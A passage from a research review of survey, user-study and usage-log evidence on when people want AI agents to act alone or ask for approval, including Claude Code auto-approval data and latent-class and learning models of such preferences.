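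The researchers analysed the answers with generalised estimating equations, a type of regression for repeated answers from the same people. This method estimates how each factor relates to the average answer and allows for the similarity between one person's answers when calculating error bars, but it doesn't identify hidden groups of respondents. With other factors held constant, respondents wanted 0.47 points more automation on average for each extra point of trust in the agent on a five-point scale. They wanted 0.16 points more if they had already used AI for the task, and 0.08 points less for each extra point of worry that automation would make life less fulfilling.

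Privacy concern had a coefficient of 0.003, effectively zero, but some people may still care about privacy when delegating. Opposite reactions could cancel out, or privacy could matter only for some tasks, and the model has no interaction terms that would detect either. Privacy worries may also reduce trust, and the coefficient would miss that effect because the model holds trust constant.

The survey's main question is also about how much work the agent does, which isn't quite the same as how much it asks. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but get approval before confirming any. That person could reasonably answer "a lot" and still want the agent to ask. Respondents who wanted at least some AI involvement also described in their own words how the AI should do the task. Of the 2,156 descriptions the researchers could classify, 66 percent included a request for help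 or collaboration, 48 percent included a request for the AI to carry out the task itself, and 26 percent included both.

Only 8.8 percent explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or the final decision, whereas eight in ten chose a permission-seeking system in Global Dialogues. The tasks and question formats both differed. People readily choose approval when a question offers it but seldom bring it up themselves. Some may take it for granted. Neither number is a good estimate of how many users want an agent to ask before a particular step.

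Shao and colleagues (2025) ran the largest survey of this kind on paid work, covering 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. According to the summary in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with an agent, and on nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary. This fits Feng and colleagues' argument that developers should choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. But a count of tasks doesn't show whether the same workers wanted more involvement throughout or different workers wanted it on different tasks.

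### Dividing up the answers of 126 drivers

A survey about cars gives the clearest estimate of how much people and tasks each contribute. Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, asked 126 drivers, most of them in Germany, how much an in-car agent should do for each of 14 functions. The drivers chose from five levels:

- Level 0: the driver does the task alone.
- Level 1: the driver does it with suggestions from the system.
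- Level 2: the system does it after the driver approves.
- Level 3: the system does it unless the driver vetoes it.
- Level 4: the system does it.

Most answers were cautious. The average level ranged from 0.53 for starting a movie to 2.77 for giving a weather update, and was 1.15 for sending a text message. When a driver chose more than one level for a function, the researchers averaged those levels for the calculation below.

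Zepf and colleagues divided the variation in these answers into three parts. One way to write this is

y_pf = m + a_p + b_f + r_pf

Here y_pf is the level that driver p chose for function f, and m is the average of all answers, about 1.57. The term a_p is how far driver p's answers are above or below those of other drivers on average, and b_f is the equivalent for function f. The remainder, r_pf, is whatever these terms don't explain. Differences between functions (b) made up 20 percent of the variance, differences between drivers (a) another 20 percent, and the remainder (r) 60 percent.

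Suppose a driver's answers are 0.5 above average overall. Answers about text messages are 0.42 below average, so the first three terms predict 1.57 + 0.5 − 0.42 = 1.65 for this driver's answer about text messages. If the driver actually chose level 4, the remainder is 2.35. Perhaps this driver sends dozens of short messages a day and hates confirming them, or perhaps the driver misread the question and would choose level 2 tomorrow.

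The remainder is the sum of a specific preference and an error, and one answer per driver and function isn't enough to separate them. More drivers or functions wouldn't help, because each new combination would have its own unknown preference and error.

Asking the drivers the same questions again a few weeks later would help separate specific preferences from noise. If their preferences hadn't changed and their errors were independent of those in the first round, the correlation between their first and second answers would equal the share of variance that isn't noise. Functions and drivers already account for 0.40 of the variance, so any excess over 0.40 would come from specific preferences. At a correlation of 0.40, the remaining variance would be all noise; at 0.70, half noise and half preference; and at 1.00, all preference.

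Even repeating the survey could mislead, because Zepf and colleagues named the functions without describing a situation. Two drivers with the same preferences would give different answers each time if one always imagined texting family and the other always imagined texting a boss.

The size of the specific preferences matters a great deal for design.

| What the developer allows to vary | Share of the variance it could match |
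| --- | --- |
| Nothing: one level for everything | 0% |
| A level for each function | 20% |
| A level for each function, plus one personal setting that raises or lowers them all | 40% |
| A separate level for every driver and function | 40% to 100% |

If the remainder is mostly noise, sensible defaults plus a single personal "caution" setting would capture nearly everything drivers care about. If it is mostly preference, that setting would miss more of their preferences than it captured, and drivers would need separate controls for each function or an agent that learned from their choices.

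These shares don't show whether drivers form classes. The 20 percent of variation between drivers could come from two distinct groups or from a smooth range of attitudes. Some of it may also come from differences in how people use rating scales, since some respondents avoid the ends.

The drivers also rated every function on twelve characteristics, such as safety risk, privacy and urgency. Zepf and colleagues used these ratings to train models that predict the preferred level, then tested each model on functions it hadn't seen in training. The correlation between the predicted and real average levels was 0.61 to 0.73, depending on the model. With only 14 functions these correlations are imprecise, but they suggest that a designer could use such characteristics to judge which of two new functions should be more autonomous. The models predicted the exact levels less reliably. One model's predicted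 averages ranged only from 1.42 to 2.03, while the real ones ranged from 0.51 to 2.81.

The models were little help in predicting what individual drivers wanted. The researchers scored them with F1, which rewards finding the levels people chose and penalises wrong guesses. On unseen functions the models scored 39.1 to 39.7 percent, while guessing all five levels for every driver scored 37.5 percent. The small gain is surprising because the models used each driver's own ratings. Knowing how risky a driver considers a function apparently adds little to a prediction of how much autonomy that driver wants. The models didn't use the drivers' scores for general trust in automation, which might have improved the predictions.

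### People who refuse every time

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 participants from the US and UK read how three AI advisors responded to eight everyday dilemmas. Then, for new tasks, they picked one advisor, or none, for each of three roles: giving advice, writing a draft that the participant could edit, and acting without the participant. Participants refused all three advisors more often as the AI's role grew, from 12 percent of choices about advice to 27 percent about drafting and 38 percent about acting.

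The comparison between consulting and acting is the most reliable because the questions about both used the same six tasks, including apologising to someone and screening job candidates. The questions about drafting used five other situations, so part of the difference between drafting and the other two could come from the tasks.

The averages describe the participants rather badly. For each role, Park and colleagues report how many of the 121 participants picked an advisor at least once, and subtracting that number from 121 gives the number who never did.

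| Role | Average refusal rate | Participants who refused every time | Number expected if everyone had the average rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consult (6 choices) | 12% | 7 | under 0.01 |
| Draft (5 choices) | 27% | 16 | 0.2 |
| Act (6 choices) | 38% | 28 | 0.4 |

If every participant had a 38 percent chance of refusing on each task, the chance of refusing on all six would be 0.38⁶, or 0.3 percent. Fewer than one person in the study would be expected to do so, but 28 did. The other 93 refused only about 19 percent of the time, so the pooled rate of 38 percent is twice their average and far below the 100 percent rate of the 28.

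This is strong evidence that people differ consistently, at least within one sitting, but weaker evidence that refusers are a separate class. A continuous range of refusal rates could give the same result if enough people were near the top, and some participants may have clicked "none" six times to finish sooner. The advisors were also unusual, since two of the three were designed to clash with the participant's values in either their recommendations or their reasons. Participants also had to choose without seeing how an advisor would handle the new task.

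Park and colleagues also checked whether people with stronger values refused more often. Using a questionnaire, they measured how much more each participant cared about one of two competing values, such as kindness and achievement, than the other. The third of participants with the strongest priorities refused drafts 41 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the third with the weakest. The strength of participants' priorities had no significant relationship with whether they refused to let the AI act. A developer could perhaps use this trait to predict who will want help with writing, but it wouldn't identify people who object to autonomous action.

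Shimizu and colleagues had far fewer participants but asked them many more questions. Fifteen annotators played shoppers with given profiles and decided whether an agent should buy automatically, confirm first or not buy. One annotator judged all 270 cases, and the others judged 60 each. Most cases changed a single detail, for instance by making a returnable item a final sale or removing the product information the shopper cared about. "Confirm first" was the most common answer.

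The annotators often disagreed with each other, but each was fairly predictable. A simple model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers predicted that person's other answers with a median score of 0.79 (range 0.61 to 0.93). These personal models also beat every pooled policy the researchers tried, which random errors alone wouldn't explain. That comparison matters more than the scores themselves, because always guessing "confirm first" might also do quite well on such data.

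What the models learned from someone's clothing purchases didn't carry over to hotel bookings. It should have carried over better if personal differences mostly reflected general caution. This makes it more plausible that a good part of the 60 percent in the car survey reflects real preference, but a study of fifteen people role-playing as shoppers can't establish how much.

### Experiments that fit choice models

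No one appears to have published a latent class or mixed logit model of when people want a software agent to act and when they want it to ask. Surveys therefore provide no direct estimate of how many user classes exist, how large they are or what the users in each want.

The nearest example is a study of driving. In *Driver Heterogeneity in Willingness to Give Control to Conditional Automation*, Ansar, Alsaleh and Farooq (2023) had 68 people drive in a virtual-reality simulator, where they could hand control to the car. Sixteen scenarios varied the weather, light, traffic and whether the driver had another task, such as reading a virtual newspaper. Drivers handed over control in 129 of 172 drives. They did so 82 percent of the time when they had another task and 68 percent when they didn't.

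Ansar and colleagues fitted a mixed logit model and a latent class model in which preferences can also vary within each class. They describe two classes, "internalizers" and "externalizers", after the psychological terms for people who believe they control events in their own lives and people who believe outside forces do. Willingness to hand over control varied more among the internalizers.

The study averaged only about two and a half drives per person, so the evidence for exactly two classes is weak and depends heavily on the assumed utility formula. Students made 119 of the 172 drives. The choice also differed from an act-or-ask choice, because the driver decided when to hand over control and the car never had to decide whether to ask.

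Other studies use similar methods for related questions. *Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (2024) fits a two-class latent class logit to people's decisions about whether to use ChatGPT. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) uses a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between options with varying features, to find out which ethical principles they value in AI systems. Neither study gives people a choice between an agent that acts and one that asks.

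*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) sorts participants into three profiles by whether they would turn to an AI, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest in 30 scenarios. Participants in the profile most favourable to AI chose it 32.8 percent of the time, only slightly more than the 28.3 percent for the whole sample. The profiles come from k-means clustering, so they aren't evidence of separate groups.

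Survey evidence on general attitudes to AI is easier to find. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* describes at least six ways of thinking about AI, based on a survey of 2,911 UK adults and five focus groups. However, general attitudes may be a poor guide to setting a default for each group. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, respondents' overall attitude to AI had no significant relationship with how much of a task they wanted AI to do, once the model included trust in the specific agent and the other factors.

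Researchers could fill some of this gap without collecting new data. Zepf and colleagues have published their data, which contain 14 linked answers from each of 126 drivers. Researchers could try a latent class model on these data, though the sample is probably too small to identify a small class reliably. A better experiment would give several hundred people cases like those of Shimizu and colleagues, in which one detail changes at a time, and would repeat a few of the cases.

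### Hypothetical answers and unusual samples

Survey respondents don't have to live with the choices they report. Someone who chooses "confirm first" doesn't have to answer dozens of confirmations a week, and someone who chooses "buy automatically" doesn't have to return an unwanted purchase. The bias could therefore go in either direction. Surveys probably overstate how much people want to be asked about frequent, low-stakes tasks, because it is easier to imagine one confirmation than hundreds. For rare and expensive mistakes, they may overstate people's willingness to let an agent act.

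Some hypothetical answers are hard to take literally. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* asked people what one-time price they would pay for an automated version of each task. The median was $10, but the highest answer was $200,000. Prices could in principle show how strongly people feel, which a choice between acting and asking often can't. But a few answers that high would distort an average.

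Carefully written scenarios can still be informative. Shimizu and colleagues cite earlier research in which judgements about invented cases tracked real behaviour in at least one field, especially when people compared two cases side by side. Their own annotators were further removed from real behaviour, because they were deciding for an invented shopper with someone else's money.

Preferences may also change once people have used an agent. People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task. Experience may have made them more willing, or people who were already willing may have tried it first. If experience is the cause, a survey of beginners will soon be out of date.

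The samples in the more detailed studies are far from representative. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 62 percent of respondents viewed AI positively and 54 percent used language models at least daily. The same paper cites a 2025 Pew survey in which half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The drivers Zepf and colleagues surveyed had an average age of 31, and more than a third were students.

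A default affects an agent's users, and enthusiastic early adopters may resemble them more closely than a national sample in which half the people wouldn't use the agent. But a sample of early adopters can become less representative as the product spreads. Suppose 30 percent of enthusiasts and 60 percent of everyone else want an agent to ask before sending emails. In a sample with 80 percent enthusiasts, 36 percent would want it to ask. If only 40 percent of users were enthusiasts, the share among users would be 48 percent, even though each group's preferences were the same.

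An analyst who recorded each respondent's experience could correct for this by reweighting the answers. But reweighting works only for groups in the sample, and *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* excluded people who had never used AI.

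## Evidence from behaviour: user studies and usage records

Unlike survey respondents, people who use an agent experience the consequences of their choices. But the choices in usage records depend on how well the agent works, the product's default settings and users' habits, as well as on what users want.

### Twenty people and 400 web tasks

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, looked for groups of users in records of how people worked with a web agent. Twenty people aged 20 to 30 each completed 20 tasks with CowPilot, a browser extension in which an agent proposes one action at a time, such as clicking a button. The user can let the agent proceed, pause it or take over. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and chose another ten. The 400 task records make up the dataset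 CowCorpus.

The researchers summarised each person's behaviour with four measures. An intervention here is an unbroken run of steps by the human.

- Frequency is the number of interventions divided by the total number of steps.
- Intensity is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps.
- Position is how far through the task the human steps come on average, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.
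- The handback rate is the share of interventions after which the agent takes at least one more step.

Suppose a task takes ten steps and the user does the fifth, sixth and tenth. The user has intervened twice, so the frequency is 0.2. The intensity is 3/7, or 0.43, the position is 0.7, and the handback rate is 0.5 because the agent resumed after only the first intervention.

Guo and colleagues then grouped the participants with k-means, which places k centres among the data points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. They set k to four and named the resulting groups.

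| Group | How often users step in | When they step in | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | They tend to keep control |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | They sometimes hand control back |
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | No clear pattern | The agent does most tasks from start to finish |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | They consistently hand control back |

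### Whether there are four groups

The evidence for these four groups is weak. K-means always returns as many clusters as the analyst requests, even if the data contain no separate groups. With 20 participants, the clusters average five people each. The paper calls the groups distinct and stable, but it doesn't compare four clusters with three or five, or check whether the same people would be grouped together in new data.

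According to the paper, most of the differences between participants come from how often they stepped in and how often they handed control back. If people varied smoothly in both, dividing them into four clusters would produce roughly four quadrants. Some of the measures are also correlated for arithmetical reasons. People who intervene more often usually take more steps, and an intervention near the end of a task leaves the agent little chance to resume.

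Another problem is that the formulas for position and handback give zero divided by zero for hands-off users who never intervened. The analyst or the software has to fill in a number, which k-means then uses as if it were observed behaviour. A handback rate of 0 would move these users towards the takeover group, while a rate of 1 would move them towards the collaborative group.

The takeover group is also very small. The paper counts 131 steps in the group's data, 11 of them interventions. The average participant's 20 tasks took about 157 steps, so "takeover" may describe about one person, unless the researchers left out some of the group's data. The paper's total of 1,476 human steps is also hard to reconcile with its averages per task, which imply about 500.

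Even a lasting difference between users in these measures may not reflect how much they want an agent to act on its own. Participants stepped in when the agent made a mistake, got stuck in a loop, or couldn't handle a captcha or a drop-down menu, and when they had a preference they hadn't mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste. With a more capable agent, some hands-on users would become hands-off without any change in what they want. Something like this happened inside Anthropic, where the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

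CowCorpus allows a better test. An analyst could group participants using only the ten shared tasks, group them again using the ten tasks they chose themselves, and check whether people stay in the same group. If they did, that would be decent evidence of lasting differences between people, but it wouldn't show that they fall into distinct groups, because the same result could occur if their habits varied continuously.

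### Predicting when users will step in

Guo and colleagues trained two language models to predict, before each of the agent's steps, whether the user would intervene. They report accuracy improvements of 61.4 to 63.4 percent, which are percentage points gained from a very low base. The better model, Gemma 27B, went from 23.9 to 85.3 percent of steps correct. A program that always predicted "no intervention" would also have scored 85.3 percent, because users intervened at only 37 of the 251 test steps. The trained Gemma model correctly predicted 8 of those 37 interventions and gave 8 false alarms.

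Gemma did better on timing, measured by a score that gives credit for picking the exact step and subtracts some for earlier false alarms. It scored 0.303, compared with 0.293 for Claude 4 Sonnet, which was not trained on these data, and 0 for never predicting an intervention.

To test whether the groups needed different models, the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model, LLaVA 8B, on each group's records. They left out the hands-off group because it had no interventions to predict. The hands-on and collaborative models each had the best timing score for their own group. The hands-on model also did best for takeover users, which the researchers attribute to the takeover group having 11 intervention steps, compared with 37 for the hands-on group.

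This is the study's most direct evidence that the groups matter, but it isn't strong. If the labels were meaningless and each model were equally likely to be best for any group, at least two of the three groups would do best with their own model 26 percent of the time. The researchers also split the data by task, so the same people could appear in both training and testing, and a model could do well by learning a few individuals' habits. A better test would use people who weren't in the training data and compare the real groups with random groups of the same size.

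Finally, the researchers built PlowPilot, a version of CowPilot that asks for the user's input only when the model predicts that the user will intervene. Sixteen people tried it, including four of the original participants. Averaged over six questions, their ratings were 36.8 percent higher than the original participants' ratings of CowPilot. The average rating for whether the agent helped them finish faster rose from 4.05 to 5.25 out of 7.

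The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two agents, and the four people who came back may have liked the first agent more than the 16 who didn't return. The study also had no version that used one model for everybody, so the ratings can't show that the groups helped. An agent that simply asked less often might have done just as well.

### What people choose and what benefits them

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Each game offered a different form of AI assistance, in random order, and players decided on every turn whether to use it. An "advisor" recommended a move that the player could change. A "coach" commented on the player's own move. A "delegate" made the move, and the player couldn't veto it. All three ran on the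 same model.

After the games, participants said which one they would use if they played again.

| Type of help | Would choose it again | Used it for at least one offer | Average share of offers made with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisor | 44% | 72% | 55% |
| Delegate | 19% | 65% | 49% |
| Coach | 15% | 62% | 43% |
| None | 21% | – | – |

More than twice as many people preferred the advisor as preferred the delegate, but participants used the two almost equally often. Asking people for their favourite doesn't distinguish those who would happily use the delegate as a second choice from those who would never use it. A developer who read the first column as four groups of users would miss how many people were willing to use several of the options.

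Players also wanted more help with making offers than with deciding whether to accept one. They used the AI for 43 to 55 percent of their offers but for only 26 to 29 percent of their decisions about other players' offers. Use for those decisions fell over the rounds of a game, while use for offers stayed fairly steady.

Groups did best when they had access to the delegate. Zhu and colleagues measured a group's gains from trade as a share of the most it could have gained. Groups without AI averaged 0.537. Access to the delegate raised this by 0.084, compared with 0.026 for the coach and 0.006 for the advisor. The delegate's gain had a p-value of 0.033, which rose to 0.10 after correction for three comparisons, so the evidence for it is suggestive at best. The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment, although the recruitment, pay and game were the same.

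The researchers conclude that people's preferences conflict with what makes them better off, which may be true for the group but is less clear for individuals. In the games with a delegate, players who never used it for offers gained slightly more on average than those who did (0.218 compared with 0.201). They may have been better bargainers, or may have benefited from good offers made by other players' delegates. Participants also didn't know that the AI was better than most people at the game, so keeping control was a reasonable precaution.

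Players who asked the advisor for an offer submitted it unchanged 71 percent of the time. Their veto made no difference to the offer on those turns, yet many still preferred the advisor, so people can value a veto even if they usually don't use it.

The 20 students in *Assistant or Actor?* also answered from experience rather than imagination. After each of five tasks with an agent, they rated how much they wanted it to ask before acting, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.65 for sending an email to a professor and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks. The standard deviation was 0.81 for the email but 1.27 to 1.47 for the rest, so the students mostly agreed about the email and disagreed about tasks such as planning a schedule. An agent that asked by default before sending an email would have suited nearly all of them, though 20 computer science students are a narrow sample.

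### New and experienced users of Claude Code

Anthropic has behavioural data from many more people. The rise in full auto-approval, from roughly 20 percent of sessions among newer Claude Code users to over 40 percent by 750 sessions, comes from people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Interruptions rose too, from 5 percent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts.)

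Experienced users auto-approve more but also interrupt more, which doesn't fit a single scale from cautious to bold. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. In either case, a measure of intervention frequency like the one in CowCorpus could classify someone who had just switched to auto-approval as more hands-on than before.

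The rise in auto-approval has at least three possible explanations.

People may change. After a few hundred sessions without a disaster, someone who used to check every command may no longer see the point.

The share of users who auto-approve may rise with experience because cautious users leave. Suppose 20 percent of new users always auto-approve, the other 80 percent never do, and nobody changes. If the first group is 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, about 40 percent of the users who get that far will be auto-approvers.

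Alternatively, people may discover the setting over time. Manual approval was the default, and perhaps 40 percent of users wanted auto-approval from the first day but half of them took a while to find the setting or get round to changing it.

| Explanation | One person's use of auto-approval over time | People who left early, compared with those who stayed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People change | Rises gradually | Similar at first |
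| Cautious people leave | Stays level | Used auto-approval less from the start |
| People discover the setting | Jumps once and then stays level | Similar at first |

Anthropic suggests that the gradual rise reflects steadily growing trust, and notes that the default may account for part of it. But the average would also rise smoothly if many people discovered the setting at different times and each changed their behaviour suddenly.

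A simple check would be to look at the first 50 sessions of users who reached 750. If they were already auto-approving 40 percent of those early sessions, the explanation is that other people left. If they started at 20 percent, they either changed or discovered the setting. To tell which, a developer could show the setting to a random half of new users on their first day. If discovery is the explanation, that half should reach 40 percent almost immediately.

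The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users, and a typical user may never resemble them. Anthropic published these figures on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five sessions a day. They also reached their later sessions when newer models were available, so some of their extra trust may have come from improvements in the product.

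### What an approval means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent. High acceptance rates do not necessarily mean that users hardly ever want the agent to ask.

A user's answer to a permission prompt shows whether they accept the action, but not whether they wanted to be asked. If 3 percent of proposed commands are bad, a user who reads every prompt and rejects only the bad commands will approve 97 percent, and may be glad to see every prompt. Another user may approve 97 percent because the prompts are a nuisance, and reject the rest because they look unfamiliar. The two users have the same approval rate, but the first wants the agent to ask by default and the second wants it to act.

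Users can also approve commands by reflex, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed. An approval from someone who didn't read the prompt provides almost no information about that command. It does suggest that the prompt was ineffective, which is a good reason to replace it, but it isn't evidence that the user wanted the agent to act alone.

The approval rate also leaves out the people with the strongest preference for autonomy. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. These sessions contribute few or no prompts to the total. As more people turn prompts off, the approval rate can rise or fall even if nobody's preferences change. Its rise from 93 to 97 percent could reflect better commands, quicker clicking or a different mix of users.

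Clicking "don't ask again" shows more directly whether a user wants the agent to ask. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have clicked this for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses permissions. This measure is still crude, because it counts someone who did so once the same as someone who does so every day. Users may also allow more than they intend. Five percent have a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43 percent have rules for programs such as Python that are almost as broad in practice, though some of them probably only wanted to stop being asked about Python.

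The default setting also affects these records. Willison, who writes a blog about software, quotes Anthropic staff saying that "almost every single person" there uses auto mode. But auto mode is the default inside Anthropic, so employees may use it because they like it or because they never changed the setting.

Comparing two defaults would show how many people choose a mode and how many keep the one they are given. Suppose a developer randomly assigns new users either manual approval or auto mode as their default. If 40 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second end up in auto mode, then about 40 percent choose auto mode whatever the default, 10 percent choose manual approval whatever the default, and 50 percent keep the default. This assumes that nobody rejects a mode just because it is the default. With records from only one group, the 50 percent who keep the default would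 look as if they preferred it. Anthropic's switch to auto mode in August 2026 allows a before-and-after comparison, but random assignment would be better, because models and users also change over time.

### Expertise depends on the task

Claude Code users may differ in how much they delegate because they differ in expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and had Claude rate the user's expertise in each one on a five-point scale. Each prompt led to about five agent actions in a typical novice session and about 12 in expert sessions.

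The raw gap in actions between novices and experts exaggerates the effect of expertise, which matters to a developer deciding whether to give experts a more autonomous agent. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale went with 9 percent more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that is about 41 percent more, compared with 140 percent in the raw figures. Expert users also tend to write more precise instructions, and precision is one of the signs Claude looked for when rating expertise, so the direction of cause and effect is unclear.

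The ratings apply to a person working on a particular task, so "expert" isn't a user class here either. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert when specifying how a script should reconcile accounts. The study covers about 235,000 people, with an average of 1.7 sessions each, so it can't show how often the same person moves between levels.

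The study helps explain why users reject so many more plans than individual commands. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions in a session, such as what to build, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. They apparently care much more about some kinds of decision than others. An agent that asked before choosing an approach but not before editing each file might suit many users who look neither cautious nor bold.

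It also makes it more plausible that struggling people stop using the product. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19 percent of novices' sessions failed with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 percent at the other levels. Giving up on a session may be a first step toward giving up on the product.

Usage records can give a false picture of people's preferences if the task is ignored. On Anthropic's public API, 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. People are unlikely to want more say over the simpler tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

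### When a habit looks like a type

A person who has auto-approved the last hundred sessions will probably auto-approve the next one. They may have a lasting preference for auto-approval, or the habit may have formed through repetition. Economists call the effect of past choices on later ones state dependence. James Heckman, who did much to develop the idea, distinguished it from lasting differences between people.

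Suppose all new users are identical. On the first task, each has an even chance of choosing "act" or "ask", and every choice makes the same choice more likely next time:

P(act) = (1 + past "act" choices) / (2 + all past choices)

Someone who chooses "act" first has a two-thirds chance of choosing it again, and after two "act" choices the chance is three quarters. After three tasks, users will be split evenly between zero, one, two and three "act" choices.

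The evenly spread population in the earlier example gave the same result, and two classes fitted it perfectly, so an analyst could find two "types" among people who all started out the same. More choices from each person would never distinguish the habit from evenly spread fixed rates, because any sequence of choices, however long, is equally likely under both explanations.

The developer can distinguish habits from fixed rates by randomly setting each user's first choice, half to "act" and half to "ask". If habits work as above, 67 percent of the users set to "act" and 33 percent of those set to "ask" will choose "act" next. If everyone has a fixed rate, both figures will be 50 percent.

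Shorter-lived habits are easier to detect. Suppose only the last choice matters:

u_t = a + h·y_(t−1)

Here y is 1 if the person chose "act" last time and 0 if they chose "ask". The number a is the person's lasting preference, and h is the strength of the habit. With a = −1 and h = 2 for everyone, a person repeats the last choice 73 percent of the time. A population split equally between people who choose "act" 84 percent of the time and people who choose it 16 percent of the time would give the same figure for neighbouring choices, but the two populations would differ for choices further apart.

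| Choices compared | Match if only the last choice matters | Match if people have fixed types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One after the other | 73% | 73% |
| Two apart | 61% | 73% |
| Five apart | 51% | 73% |

An analyst can therefore estimate both at once by letting a vary from person to person and including h for the habit. A model without h overstates how much people differ, while the habit looks too strong if everyone is given the same a. When the records begin after a person has been using the agent for some time, habits formed earlier can look like part of a.

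Another approach, the latent transition model, lets people change class. Each person starts in one class and may move to another between periods, with probabilities that the analyst estimates. Suppose 20 percent of users start in a class that auto-approves, and each month 10 percent of the others join it and nobody goes back. After three months, the auto-approving class will contain 1 − 0.8 × 0.9³, or 42 percent, of users. That is close to the rise in auto-approval in Claude Code, but so was the result of the example in which cautious people left. To compare these explanations, the analyst can add a third state for people who have stopped using the product and estimate how often people in each class enter it.

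### Classes of people who learn

A latent transition model can show that people moved without showing why. Sfeir, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework*, model the learning itself. "Reinforcement learning" here is a psychological theory of how people learn from outcomes, not the AI training method of the same name. A person has an expected value Q for each option and revises it after choosing that option:

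Q_new = Q_old + α × (r − Q_old)

Here r is the actual outcome and α is the learning rate, from 0 to 1. Utility depends on Q, with sensitivity β, and includes a constant for any preference that doesn't depend on expectations. A logit model converts utilities into choice probabilities as before. In the latent class version, each class has its own learning rate, sensitivity and constants, and may start with different expectations.

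In the paper's example, a driver expects two routes to take 25 minutes each but slightly prefers route B and chooses it 73 percent of the time. One day route B takes 30 minutes. A driver with a learning rate of 0.1 now expects it to take 25.5 minutes and still chooses it 62 percent of the time. A driver with a learning rate of 0.9 expects 29.5 minutes and chooses it only 3 percent of the time. If a model doesn't account for learning, it could wrongly classify these two drivers as having opposite tastes.

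The same thing could happen with agents. Suppose the utility of letting an agent send an email is its expected value compared with asking. This starts at 0.5 for everyone, so all users choose "act" 62 percent of the time. A good outcome is worth 1, a bad one is worth −3, and the learning rate is 0.5. One good email raises the expected value to 0.75 and the chance of choosing "act" to 68 percent, while one bad email lowers them to −1.25 and 22 percent. In this model, people learn only about the option they choose, so the user with the bad email will seldom let the agent act again and see it do better. One early mistake could therefore make two identical users look like different types for a long time. Oh and colleagues found that trust fell sharply after a single overstep, which suggests that this could happen in practice.

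Sfeir and colleagues applied their model to data from 83 people who each made 20 choices between two routes. One route always took 5 minutes. The other took 2 minutes 60 percent of the time and 7 minutes otherwise, but participants didn't know the odds. They made ten choices in a driving simulator, where they had to sit through the journey, and ten in an online survey, where they were told how long the journey would have taken. The researchers randomly chose whether each person started with the simulator or the survey.

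| Order | Chose the uncertain route in the simulator | Chose the uncertain route in the survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator first | 67% | 70% |
| Survey first | 66% | 43% |

People who had already driven the routes gave quite different survey answers from people who hadn't. Because the order of the drive and the survey was random, this is better evidence that experience changes choices than a comparison of new and experienced Claude Code users. It is also another reason to doubt surveys of beginners.

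The model identified three classes, which differed in how much people stuck with the option that seemed best, how much they explored, and whether their behaviour changed between the simulator and the survey. But the researchers had removed participants who chose the same route every time, reducing the sample from 103 to 83. Those people are the most likely to have fixed preferences, so the remaining sample probably overstates how much people learn. Dropping everyone who always wants the agent to ask would be the equivalent in act-or-ask data, and could remove the group a developer was looking for.

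To use this kind of model for an agent, an analyst would need each user's choices in order, what happened after each one, and the default in force at the time. Fitting a learning model without classes and a latent class model without learning would also be sensible, since either might explain the data just as well. Companies that run agents have most of these records, but outside researchers generally don't. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside institutions design studies of Claude usage but gave them only aggregated results, not the raw conversations. Under that arrangement, the company would have to fit the model itself.

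## Training experiments that allow for different preferences

Researchers have also tried to account for differences between people while training a language model, instead of fitting a separate choice model first. Most of this work uses comparisons of chatbot answers. Only some of the methods can represent two groups that want opposite things, which is important if some users want an agent to act and others want it to ask.

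### Preferences of varying strength

*MixDPO* starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which scores a response y to a prompt x by how much more likely training has made it:

r(x, y) = ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before. If a person preferred response y_w to response y_l, then Δr is the score of y_w minus the score of y_l, and the loss that training tries to reduce is

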